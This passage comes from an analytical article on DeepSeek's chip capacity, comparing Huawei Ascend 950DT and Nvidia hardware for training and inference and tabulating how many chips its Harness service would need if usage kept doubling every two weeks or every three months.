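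In the middle hardware estimate, 50,000 950DTs could instead serve about 13 times the November Harness traffic. Training on Huawei's chips gives up more inference capacity for the same amount of training than training on Nvidia's would, because Huawei's chips are weaker at training than at inference. Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does the training work of eight to ten Ascend chips, but the inference work of only about three. If DeepSeek could choose freely, it would train on Nvidia GPUs and serve users on Huawei chips.

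Training in 2027 would worsen the conflict because it would take chips from the early deliveries, before Ulanqab opens. Some of the training could run on the same machines as Harness. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends most of its time generating trial answers, which is ordinary inference and can run at night, when fewer customers are active. The main training run is harder to fit around Harness because thousands of chips have to work in sync without interruption.

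The V5 plan could also fail. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek earlier tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. If that happened again, Huawei chips would be freed for inference, but V5 would depend on GPUs that DeepSeek can't legally buy in China.

### If use kept doubling

The number of daily Harness users doubled about every two weeks in October. The next table shows how much traffic there would be if it grew at that pace from 92 trillion tokens a day on November 4, and how much if it doubled every three months instead. These are calculations, not forecasts, and they count six months as 26 weeks. The chip numbers use the middle estimate of 3,800 Ascend 950DTs for the November traffic and assume that the software and the mix of tokens stay the same.

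| | After two months | After four months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two weeks: tokens per day | 1,850 trillion | 37,400 trillion | 754,000 trillion |
| 950DTs needed | 77,000 | 1.5 million | 31 million |
| Doubling every three months: tokens per day | 146 trillion | 232 trillion | 368 trillion |
| 950DTs needed | 6,000 | 9,600 | 15,200 |

On the fast path, Harness would outgrow all 160,000 planned chips in the third week of January 2027, nearly a year before Ulanqab is due to open. By early March it would need 1.5 million 950DTs. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's entire Ascend production in 2026 at 1.5 million chips too, and most of those are weaker than the 950DT. By early May, at 60 million tokens per user, Harness would have 12.6 billion daily users, more than the world's population.

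The fast path must therefore end within months, whatever DeepSeek builds. Doubling the software's efficiency would delay this by only two weeks. If demand kept growing at that pace, DeepSeek would have to raise prices or turn users away, and the number of tokens it processed would rise only as fast as its capacity.

On the slower path, with usage doubling every three months, Harness would need about 94,000 950DTs at the end of 2027. The 160,000 planned chips could be enough until around March 2028, or three months longer if software became twice as efficient. But most of the growth would come before the new Ulanqab site is fully running, so DeepSeek would have to install the early deliveries in other data centres. In the high hardware case, Harness would outgrow the 160,000 chips by October 2027, before Ulanqab opens. These numbers exclude training, free chat and all other API customers.

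An older estimate is much less favourable. Cunningham calculated in the summer that 16,000 Ascend chips running mostly V4 Flash could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, 160,000 chips could process only 110 to 170 trillion, and even the slower path would exceed this within three months. However, by this estimate, the single cluster that DeepSeek described in October, with its 155 trillion tokens a day, would have needed the equivalent of about 146,000 to 225,000 Ascend chips, far more than any report suggests DeepSeek had. The estimate also predates V4.1 Flash and the release of DeepInfer, so it is probably too low for current Harness traffic.
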